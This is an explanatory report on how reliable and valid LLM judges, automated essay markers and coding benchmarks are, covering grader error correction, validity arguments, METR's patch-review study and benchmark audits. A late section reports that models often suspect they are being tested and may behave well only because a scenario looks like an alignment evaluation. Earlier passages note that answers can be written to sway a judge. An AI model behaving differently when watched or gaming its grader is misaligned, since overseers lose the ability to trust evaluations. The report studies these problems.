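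That last result seems to conflict with the usual advice to judge criteria one at a time, but the best approach may depend on the task. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes-or-no checks of single criteria against long research reports and records of coding agents at work. On the coding records, every model they tested lost accuracy, often ten points or more, when it had to check four or five criteria in one request. These records average about 49,000 tokens (word fragments), and the evidence for one criterion may be scattered throughout. RAND's graders had to produce an overall score, which may not benefit from searching for evidence on a single criterion.

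Judges with similar accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On the research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict. An operator who replaces one judge with another of equal accuracy may therefore unintentionally raise or lower everyone's scores.

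RAND has also released software that tests a judge before use. It makes controlled changes to answers and checks how the judge responds (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026, *Judge Reliability Harness*). Reformatting, paraphrasing or lengthening an answer shouldn't change the verdict, but making a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct should. Of the four judges tested, none was reliable on all four benchmarks. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers, but they used one prompt for comparing pairs, so a judge that scores answers singly may still be sensitive to length. People and models can also write answers deliberately to sway a judge, and measuring agreement on ordinary answers doesn't show whether this would work.

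A judge's overall verdict may not follow from its own criterion scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges rate pairs of answers on five criteria, including correctness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The criterion ratings left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. These are old models, and some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate because the instructions let them weight the criteria differently for different questions. But when the team converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a ranking, the result looked almost perfectly orderly, so someone who saw only the ranking would have no reason to suspect a problem.

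### What "human-level" means

Developers often defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. On RuVerBench, the best models appear to meet or come close to this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports, compared with 94.5% for human annotators. GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on coding records, compared with 90.5% for human annotators.

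The human figures depend on how the researchers built the reference standard. Two groups of annotators labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. Peng and colleagues then rechecked and settled each disagreement. Where the two groups had agreed, their shared label was treated as correct, which favors the human annotators because any errors they shared were not counted. The team had also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so agreement would probably be lower on an unfiltered rubric, for both people and models.

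On more subjective criteria, comparing LLM judges with human raters can become almost meaningless. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) made this comparison on several public datasets, estimating human performance by comparing each rater with the average of the others. On long answers to everyday questions, human raters matched that average 55% of the time, while three LLM judges matched the human label 65% to 72% of the time. But a rule that ignored the text and used only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%, so the LLMs' higher scores don't show that they judge better than people.

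On essays by learners of English, the same three LLM judges matched the label 14%, 15% and 30% of the time, compared with 51% for human raters. These results depend partly on how Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the labels. Nearly half of the labels fell exactly halfway between two levels, and they rounded these up. Another grader they tested, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, was on average 0.46 of a level too harsh against the rounded-up labels. When they rounded down instead, its average error was close to zero.

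Disagreement between experts also limits how accurate an automated grader can appear. If two examiners give an essay a 3 and a 4 for defensible reasons, the grader must disagree with at least one of them. Averaging their marks gives a reference score but doesn't show which reading of the rubric was right. A claim of human-level grading is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports who the human graders were, what instructions they had and how often they agreed. Even perfect agreement with experts would not show that the scores are valid, because the experts may be judging something irrelevant to the decision.

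### Panels that share mistakes

Taking a majority vote among several unreliable judges works well when their mistakes are independent. If three judges each err independently on 10% of answers, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. But if they all err on the same answers, the majority will still be wrong on 10%, even though every vote is unanimous.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how much a real panel gains. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges labelled about 1,000 items with known answers. On 51 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts that correlation, r, into the number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth:

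effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. A hundred of them would be worth about 2.5 votes.

Graders that work very differently can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with classifiers that write no explanations. They took the most confident errors of one classifier, Jev, and checked how three LLM judges had graded the same items. In 96% of cases the LLM gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. On every dataset with graded levels, the automated judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Combining their verdicts did not produce a panel clearly better than the best single judge.

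Some of those "errors" may be faults in the human labels. The raters had disagreed about many of the items, and their original instructions may have contained conventions that the judges were not given. If so, the judges were consistently performing a different task. Even then, an operator could not have learned from the judges' agreement that the human raters had labeled the answers differently.

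RuVerBench's results are more encouraging. Errors by its three leading judges overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. Its criteria are yes-or-no and its designers had removed the ambiguous ones, so judges may misunderstand fewer of them in the same way. Even so, 16% is more than chance would produce. If two judges each erred independently on 7% of items, roughly the rate these scores imply, one judge would share only about 7% of the other's errors.

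Asking one judge several times is a weaker remedy. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes, because repetition averages out random variation but not a judge's consistent mistakes. *JuryProbe* (2026) deals with panels that check facts without a reference answer. It estimates when judges are likely to miss the same false claims and sends the riskiest approvals to be checked against evidence, which adds information that another vote would not.

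### Correcting a pass rate

An operator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true pass rate from the observed one. The method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

The grader passes two groups of answers. It correctly passes a share of the good ones, equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly passes a share of the bad ones, equal to 1 minus its specificity. So:

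observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 60% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The model's true accuracy is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.75, or 53%. Suppose the judge also passes 60% of a second model's answers, but with a specificity of only 0.70 because that model's wrong answers are more persuasive. The second model's true accuracy is 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or 46%. The two models would tie on a leaderboard, although the first is seven points more accurate.

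An imperfect judge can make a model's score too high or too low. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 80%, because there are enough wrong answers that mistaken passes outnumber mistaken rejections. Above 80%, the reverse is true and the observed rate is too low. If these error rates apply to two models, raw scores also shrink the difference between them, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 15.

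The correction applies to a rate over many answers and can't fix any individual score. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checking whether recommended products exist in a catalog made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. Because these partly cancel, the overall rate was off by only four points, but 24 items still had the wrong verdict. The expert and grader at the start of this section have identical pass rates, so a correction would change nothing, yet 160 people have the wrong result. A benchmark organizer may reasonably be satisfied with an accurate rate, but a rejected job applicant needs someone to look at the answer again.

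### Assumptions and uncertainty

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if the grader does better than guessing. Otherwise sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 or less, and the denominator is zero or negative. The human labels must also be right. If the reference standard comes from a faulty benchmark test, the estimated error rates will be wrong, and the correction will pass that error into the final score.

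The most demanding assumption is that the judge's error rates are the same for the answers people checked as for the answers being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the method still works when the new set contains a different mix of right and wrong answers, if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. But as the example of persuasive wrong answers suggests, the errors may also depend on who or what wrote the answer. Training a model against the judge can change the error rates too.

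Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by a J that small greatly magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

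In Fiedler's simulations, correcting scores with shared error rates was sometimes less accurate than not correcting them. Prediction-powered inference performed better. It starts with the pass rate among the human-labelled answers, then adjusts it for the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full set and on the labelled answers. This method needs separate human labels for every model, which is expensive, and Lee and colleagues find that it can be biased when the labelled answers differ from the rest. Fiedler recommends reporting J and its uncertainty for each model before comparing corrected scores, which requires some human-labelled answers from each model even with the Rogan–Gladen method.

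The labelled sample also has to be large enough. Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate, where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, n the number of answers the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of good and bad answers that people labelled:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] ÷ J²

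Having the judge grade more answers shrinks only the first term. Suppose people have labelled 100 good and 100 bad answers from each of the two models that scored 60%. Even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 59% for the first model and from 38% to 54% for the second. The interval for the difference includes zero, so 400 human labels are not enough to establish that the first model is better. With only ten good and ten bad answers labelled, the first model's interval would run from roughly 35% to 72%.

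In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points, but the corrected rate is close to zero, and the interval is shorter because it is cut off at zero. They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then labelling more of whichever type of answer contributes more uncertainty. For the first model, that means labelling more bad answers, because the specificity estimate accounts for over two-thirds of the uncertainty from the labels.

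Very small samples can produce impossible results. In the catalog study, the specificity estimate for one catalog was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction more carefully. To estimate how often pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers made similar points, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity was 91 out of 94. The researchers recalculated the result 10,000 times with varied samples and error rates to obtain an interval. They list as a limitation that the error rates might differ across the full set, and the interval does not account for this possibility.

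### Modelling the graders

The correction formula handles pass-or-fail verdicts from one grader. Many evaluations have scores on a scale, several graders and several models. A low score might then reflect a weak answer, a harsh grader or a hard question. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a statistical method for separating these influences. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) explains the method through a fictional researcher, Florence, who grades 100 model answers from 1 to 10, then has an LLM judge grade the same answers.

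The method assumes that behind each score lies a position on a continuous hidden scale. Boundaries divide this scale into the ten marks, and the model estimates where the boundaries are. They need not be evenly spaced, so going from 5 to 6 can require a bigger improvement than going from 9 to 10. In its simplest form, the position depends only on who did the grading:

position = average + grader effect × (+1 for the LLM judge, −1 for Florence)

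Suppose the average is 0, the grader effect is −0.5 and the boundary between 6 and 7 is at 0. A logistic curve converts distance from the boundary into a probability. Florence's position is +0.5, so she has a 62% chance of giving an answer 7 or more. The judge is harsher, with a position of −0.5 and a 38% chance. Their positions differ by 1, which is twice the size of the grader effect.

Florence really wants to know which of two models is better, so the next version adds a model effect:

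position = average + grader effect + model effect

The analysis now estimates the judge's harshness together with the difference between the models. If the judge is equally harsh on both models, Florence can still rely on its scores to tell which is better.

The LLM judge might not be equally harsh on both models, because LLM judges sometimes favor answers from their own model family. Florence therefore adds a second LLM judge from the other model's family and estimates a separate effect for each combination of grader and model. If each judge scores the model from its own family higher than the other judge does, that suggests self-preference. This error is more serious than general harshness because it can reverse the models' ranking.

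With more graders, Florence can treat people and LLM judges as two groups. The analysis still estimates an effect for each grader, but it assumes that graders of the same type are similar, so it pulls the estimates for graders with few scores towards their group's average. She can then see whether LLM judges as a group are harsher than people, and whether one colleague is unusually lenient. She can also add effects for each question and each combination of grader and question, to find out whether the graders disagree mainly about particular questions.

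These estimates can explain a poor agreement figure. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was below zero, which suggests that the graders disagreed more than chance would predict. But when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average harshness from the simulated scores, agreement rose substantially. The graders had mostly used different parts of the scale, a problem that Florence could reduce by adjusting the judge's instructions. If the disagreement had been random, new instructions about strictness would not have helped.

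For pairwise comparisons, the outcome becomes the probability that a grader chooses the first answer. Florence can add the difference in length between the two answers as a predictor, with a separate effect for each grader, to see whether the judge chooses longer answers more often than she does. As with the lawyers in JudgmentBench, though, a preference for longer answers may partly reflect their quality.

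The method is Bayesian, so it combines starting assumptions about each effect with the data and produces a range of plausible values rather than a single estimate. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* recommends this approach because evaluation data are often scarce or noisy. In the self-preference example, the ranges for the important effects overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues conclude that Florence would need more data to be sure. When there are few scores, the starting assumptions can influence the result, so an operator should publish those assumptions.

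All the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated, so the examples show how the analysis works, not how biased real judges are. A grader effect measures only a difference between graders. The analysis gives the same numbers whether Florence is too generous and the LLM judge is right, or Florence is right and the judge is too harsh, so somebody still has to decide whose standard to use.

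## Validity: whether a score supports the decision based on it

An automated grader can match the experts on every answer and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a hospital chooses interpreters with a written vocabulary test. The grader might give every paper the same mark as two expert examiners, yet an applicant with full marks might be unable to follow a frightened patient who talks fast. The marks support the claim that the applicant knows many words, but not the decision to hire.

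Testing specialists judge the validity of a particular use of scores, not of the test itself. This is also the position in the US professional standards for testing, according to *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021). For example, a TOEFL band might be good evidence for placing a student in a language class but poor evidence for hiring a translator.

### From answer to decision

The ETS psychologist Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), described two threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the ability it should measure (construct underrepresentation), or its scores may partly depend on something else (construct-irrelevant variance). For example, wordy questions on a physics exam make weak readers look worse at physics than they are, and a reading passage that some candidates already know makes them look better at reading than they are. Messick thought every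 test had both problems to some degree. What counts as irrelevant depends on what the score is claimed to measure. Clear explanation may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a broader test of mathematical ability.

A working method came from Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. Researchers had plenty of advice on how to collect evidence, Kane observed, but less on which evidence a particular case needed. Kane's solution was to write out the reasoning that leads from an answer to a decision, then look for evidence for each step. *Validation of educational assessments* describes the usual four:

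1. Scoring: the score reflects how good the answer was.
2. Generalization: the candidate would get about the same score on similar tasks.
3. Extrapolation: performance on such tasks reflects performance outside the test.
4. Decision: that performance justifies the action.

According to *The interpretation-use argument*, Kane meant these as examples rather than a checklist. Williamson reproduces a five-step version for English school exams, in which the first step is to check whether the questions bring out the intended ability.

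Strong evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence for another, so *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* recommends concentrating on the most doubtful assumptions. Developers of automated graders often take the easier course of reporting agreement with human marks, which mainly concerns the first step. Williamson cites ETS guidance that this agreement is often the only evidence offered that automated scores measure the right thing.

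Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" mixes two incompatible questions, what a score means and whether it suits a particular use. Separating them helps with accountability because different parties can answer them. ETS can explain what a writing band means, but the university has to defend requiring a minimum of 4.5.

### An exam and a benchmark, step by step

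A university might count the TOEFL discussion post towards a minimum writing band, and a company might use SWE-bench Verified to decide whether an AI agent may repair its software. In both cases, the argument that the score supports the decision can fail at any step.

| Step | How the exam can fail | How the benchmark can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to score | The engine rewards a fluent post that makes false claims | The tests pass a repair that leaves the fault in place |
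| Score to similar tasks | The topic happens to suit the candidate | The model saw the repair during training |
| Similar tasks to real performance | Coursework takes reading and revision, which the post does not require | Colleagues have to read and maintain the code |
| Real performance to decision | Applicants below the minimum would have coped after a language course | Checking the repairs costs more than writing them |

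For the exam, ETS has evidence for the first step, since its engine's scores closely match those of human raters. The engine has no feature that measures truth, which does no harm if the band describes only language but matters if the university reads the band as a sign of sound argument. The second step is weak for a single post and stronger for the full writing section, which has more tasks. To check the third step, the university could compare students' bands with their later coursework, but only for the applicants it admitted, and it never learns how the others would have done.

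A benchmark score is harder to apply than an exam score because a company may not deploy the system that was tested, whereas the student who sits the exam is the one who enrolls. The company may instead deploy an application built on the same model, with different tools and with employees who check the output. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that a study of the bare model and a study of the checked output can both be sound and still not form one argument. The term "legal tasks" can also cover different kinds of work, such as answering questions about a supplied text in a benchmark and finding and citing current case law in a law firm. Reynolds mentions vendors who advertised that the design of their legal research tools prevented hallucinations (invented content). A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

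A firm gets more relevant evidence by trying the tool on its own cases and having its own lawyers check the results. But that trial supports the decision by itself, and the benchmark score adds little. Reynolds also notes that the evidence is split between developers and deployers, so neither can check the whole argument alone.

Broad claims need more support than narrow ones, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues. For example, "this model can do a software engineer's job" needs far more support than "this model repaired 60% of these faults", which needs very little. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which slightly under half came with no reported argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the benchmarks in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests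 to compare results. The review covered papers from 2018 to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better.

### Three points too high

Nagl describes a grader whose scores correlate perfectly with the experts' but are always three points too high. Its scores are valid for awarding a prize for the best script but not for deciding who passes. If the pass mark is 10, all the students the experts gave 7, 8 or 9 pass by mistake.

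Even the ranking of candidates is reliable only if the same grader scores everyone. Some systems, including the one for TOEFL, send an answer to a human rater when the engine's confidence is low. If such an engine scored every answer three points too high, a candidate who deserved 12 and was scored by a human would rank below one who deserved 10 but got 13 from the engine.

A constant error is easy to correct once found, but finding it takes independently marked scripts from both sides of the pass mark. Nagl describes a Brazilian bar-exam benchmark whose developers checked their judge on three candidates' scripts. All three had passed, so the check could not show whether the judge would pass a failing script.

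Some evidence suggests that real AI graders are too generous. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study in which AI tools typically gave higher marks on average than people did. The researchers concluded that universities can't rely on the tools for an accurate picture of a student's performance. The average difference doesn't show whether the same correction would suit every script, and studies of law exams in Nagl's review suggest it wouldn't. On four US exams, an LLM's grades correlated with the professor's at .78 to .93 when it had the professor's rubric. If the LLM's grades had differed from the professor's only by a fixed amount, the correlation would have been 1. Some of the variation probably comes from the professors.

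Agreement also differs between exams. With a sample solution and a grading scheme, an LLM judge reached a weighted kappa of .91 on a German public-law exam and .60 on a criminal-law one. The subject may not be the reason, because the public-law set had only 16 scripts, and an instructor marked one exam while assistants marked the other. The judge with ten general criteria gave grades that correlated at .76 with human ones, and its pass-or-fail results agreed with the human results at a kappa of .60. The pass-or-fail figure matters more to a student near the pass mark. The judge and the human graders disagreed most about presentation and about results that students reached by a different route from the sample solution's.

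### The Polish exam

No simple correction would have fixed the scores in the Polish study mentioned earlier, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* by Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025). Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, take a knowledge test of 50 multiple-choice questions and then write a judgment on an invented case. Passing the written part requires at least 50 of 100 points and no "cardinal" (fundamental) errors. Three AI models took the exam under the same time limits as human candidates, and the official committee marked their work. GPT-4o then marked the same three judgments.

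| Model | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions (out of 30), committee | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o's scores were 51 to 77 points too high. It also ranked Claude's judgment above GPT-4.1's and reduced a 29-point spread to five points, so these scores were unreliable even for ranking.

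The judge and the committee roughly agreed on language and style but disagreed about the law. The committee found references to provisions that don't exist, reasoning that contradicted itself and, in the judgment GPT-4.1 wrote, a legal problem that wasn't in the case. Committee members conceded that the texts had looked convincing at first. The judge's comments were mostly superficial, which suggests that it gave polished legal prose credit meant for legal skill.

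More accurate scoring might not have reproduced the committee's decision, because the judge's instructions assigned points to eight criteria that did not include freedom from cardinal errors.

In the same study, scores on the knowledge test did not reliably predict performance on new questions or in writing. The researchers chose a setup that searched legal sources before answering because it had done best on 249 questions from earlier exams. GPT-4.1 scored 88.4% on those questions but 74% on the real exam, where a simpler setup that they tried afterwards scored 84%. The new exam had just 50 questions and may have differed in difficulty. Still, a setup chosen because it did best on old questions is likely to score lower on new ones. Knowledge did not carry over to writing either. Bielik answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but received 8 points for its judgment.

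Three texts and one judge are too few to establish how often this happens, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the judge had both the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, so an operator can't assume that providing them makes the scores valid.

### Ofqual's principles for AI marking

Ofqual does not allow AI alone to determine a student's mark. Its rules require human judgment, and it has also cited the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It encourages work on AI for quality assurance, such as comparing human markers' results with a machine's to see which markers may need retraining. Its stated priorities are fairness to students, valid qualifications, security, public confidence and room for innovation. Williamson's paper, which Ofqual published to support discussion rather than to set new rules, develops these priorities into principles for judging an AI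 marker.

Agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that a program's scores are valid. Williamson distinguishes four claims a developer might make: that the program predicts human marks, complements human markers, replicates what they do or improves on them. Agreement alone can support only the first. It also proves less when the evidence that the human marks are valid is weak. When two people disagree, the cause is often one person's quirks, but a program that disagrees with people may be making the same mistake on thousands of scripts.

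High agreement can also come from the wrong features. Long essays with varied vocabulary tend to be good ones, so a program could predict marks well from length and vocabulary without assessing the argument. This works until students find out and start writing for the program. Williamson therefore relays advice to test a marking system under real conditions, with students who know a machine will mark their work.

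The evidence should also match the stakes, so a program that is the only marker of a decisive exam needs much more of it than one that double-checks a human marker. Evidence from one exam doesn't automatically apply to another, which is a problem in England because exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand. Some researchers want people to mark a sample of answers to every new question as a check, although they admit this removes much of the saving from automated marking.

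Explaining an LLM's marks is also a problem. Ofqual's conditions require a mark to take account of all the admissible evidence in an answer. An exam board that uses an LLM can prove that it gave the model the whole script, but without further tests it can't rule out that the mark depended only on the first half. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle this, because they may not match how it arrived at the mark.

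Williamson concludes that there are sound arguments for AI marking under the right conditions, but that current evidence doesn't support it for high-stakes exams in general. Each exam board would have to make the case for its own questions and students.

### Separate checks by student group

A grader can score one group inaccurately even when its average error is small. Suppose an engine marks 900 native speakers 0.1 points too high and 100 second-language writers 0.9 points too low. The average error is zero, and the overall correlation may be excellent. Williamson cites a definition of fairness as comparable validity for each relevant group, which means repeating the main checks for each group.

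The simplest check compares the average gap between automated and human marks across groups. It can mislead because many engines overmark weak scripts and undermark strong ones, so a group with lower marks will seem to benefit. A second check compares the automated marks of students from different groups whose work is of the same quality, as far as human marks can show. If those marks still differ between groups, the engine is probably responding to something other than quality in the students' writing.

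Williamson describes a 2024 study in which Johnson and Zhang had GPT-4o score essays and guess each writer's race or ethnicity. The model was better at guessing ethnicity than at predicting the score, and the gap between its marks and human marks varied with the group it guessed. The researchers couldn't determine which features of the essays were responsible. They used one older model with no example essays in its instructions, so the size of the effect may not apply to other systems.

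These checks treat the human marks as correct, but those marks may be unfair. Nagl cites research showing that grades in German state law exams differ by gender and by the origin of a candidate's name. Such differences don't prove bias, since the groups may have had different preparation. But an engine that learned from biased marks would pass every comparison with those marks. Messick argued that if a test accurately records a real difference in skill, the consequences are a matter for social policy, but if something irrelevant caused the difference, the test is at fault. To tell which is the case, an exam board needs evidence from outside the marking, such as how students from each group do in later study.

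An exam board that sends unusual scripts to human markers as a safeguard can still treat groups differently. If second-language writers produce more unusual scripts, humans will mark their work more often than other students' work. Williamson recommends monitoring which students' work the system sends to human markers, as well as the marks students receive.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

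A model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified has written code that passes the tests for 60% of the benchmark's bugs. In a real project, a maintainer also reviews a proposed change (a patch) before adding it to the code. In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a study that directly tested how benchmark scores relate to real performance by measuring how often maintainers would accept patches that had passed the tests.

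Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any.

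Maintainers can be inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted its patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. In METR's summary, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were unacceptable.

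The reasons for rejection matter for validity. Some patches did not fix the fault or broke other code, so they should not have passed the tests, and the argument failed at scoring. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were not meant to measure those qualities, so the score was accurate for what they were meant to measure, and anyone who read it as the share of usable patches would be responsible for that mistake.

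The gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR did not include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes do, the real gap is larger. METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject, which could make the gap look larger than it is. It checked this on 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch, which made little difference.

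METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, since they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents. The maintainers reviewed patches for old faults without their usual automatic checks, and might have recognized some of the human patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since overtaken. METR also found that maintainer acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this evidence weak. When it counted only models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was not statistically significant.

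METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. A company choosing between two agents can reasonably start with their SWE-bench scores, though METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. To decide how many reviewers it can do without, a company needs a study more like METR's, run on its own code.

### When a model recognizes the test

Messick's example of a reading passage that some candidates already know has a counterpart in AI testing. A model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a revealing file name. This hardly matters for some tests, such as coding tests, where the model still has to write code that works. It matters much more when a developer wants to know how a model will behave, for example whether it will stay within its permissions when nobody is checking. If a model behaves well because the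 situation looks like a test, its score is little evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, even if the grader scored every response correctly.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

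A model that considers whether it is being tested might still behave as it would otherwise. One check is to compare its behavior when it does and doesn't mention a test. But when it mentions one in 96% of cases, few cases are left without a mention, and those may differ in other ways, such as being simpler. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. A developer who cites good behavior in such a test as grounds for release therefore needs further evidence, such as records of what the model does in ordinary use.

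## Audits of graders and benchmarks

Some faults in a grader are found only after people have relied on its scores for months or years. An audit is a documented check of a grader, its tasks or its results against a stated standard, by someone with the power to report faults. It differs from validation, which takes place before use. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that many unit tests in the original SWE-bench were too specific and many task descriptions too vague, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three engineers reviewed each task, and the 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified.

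An audit also differs from monitoring, which is the routine checking an operator does while a grader is in use. For example, ETS's raters review random samples of TOEFL posts. Monitoring can reveal that scores are drifting, but the operator usually takes the questions and the rubric as given, whereas an auditor may conclude that the questions are the problem.

### What an auditor needs

To find out why a score is wrong, an auditor needs the tasks exactly as the test taker saw them, the grader's code or prompt, the version of the rubric used, the raw answers and the verdict on each item. A leaderboard gives only a percentage, but the verdicts for some benchmarks are public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page has 67,000 of them, one for each of 134 systems on each of the 500 tasks. An auditor could use them to find tasks that weak systems pass and strong ones fail, which may mean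 the task is faulty.

Many faults show up only when the auditor compares these materials. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, while the grading script searched for drug names such as Foscarnet. The instruction and the script each look reasonable alone, and the task had passed several rounds of expert review.

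Without the raw answers, an auditor may repeat the grader's mistake. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two LLMs rechecked 150 recorded runs of agents operating websites or desktop programs, all of which the official grader had marked as failures. The two models found 14 and 10 runs in which the agent had succeeded when they were given screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them.

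A useful audit record gives the exact version of the benchmark, how the auditor chose the sample, what counts as a fault, and the verdict each reviewer reached before any discussion. It should also include the evidence for each fault and, later, what the benchmark's owner did about it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tie each finding to a saved version of the code, because a fault that the owner has since repaired could otherwise look invented. For one of their four benchmarks, they could not obtain the software package that contained the grading scenarios, so they could not work out which scores a faulty tool might affect.

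### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

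OpenAI concluded that 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%) had material faults in their tests or descriptions. In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. In 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The other seven had various faults.

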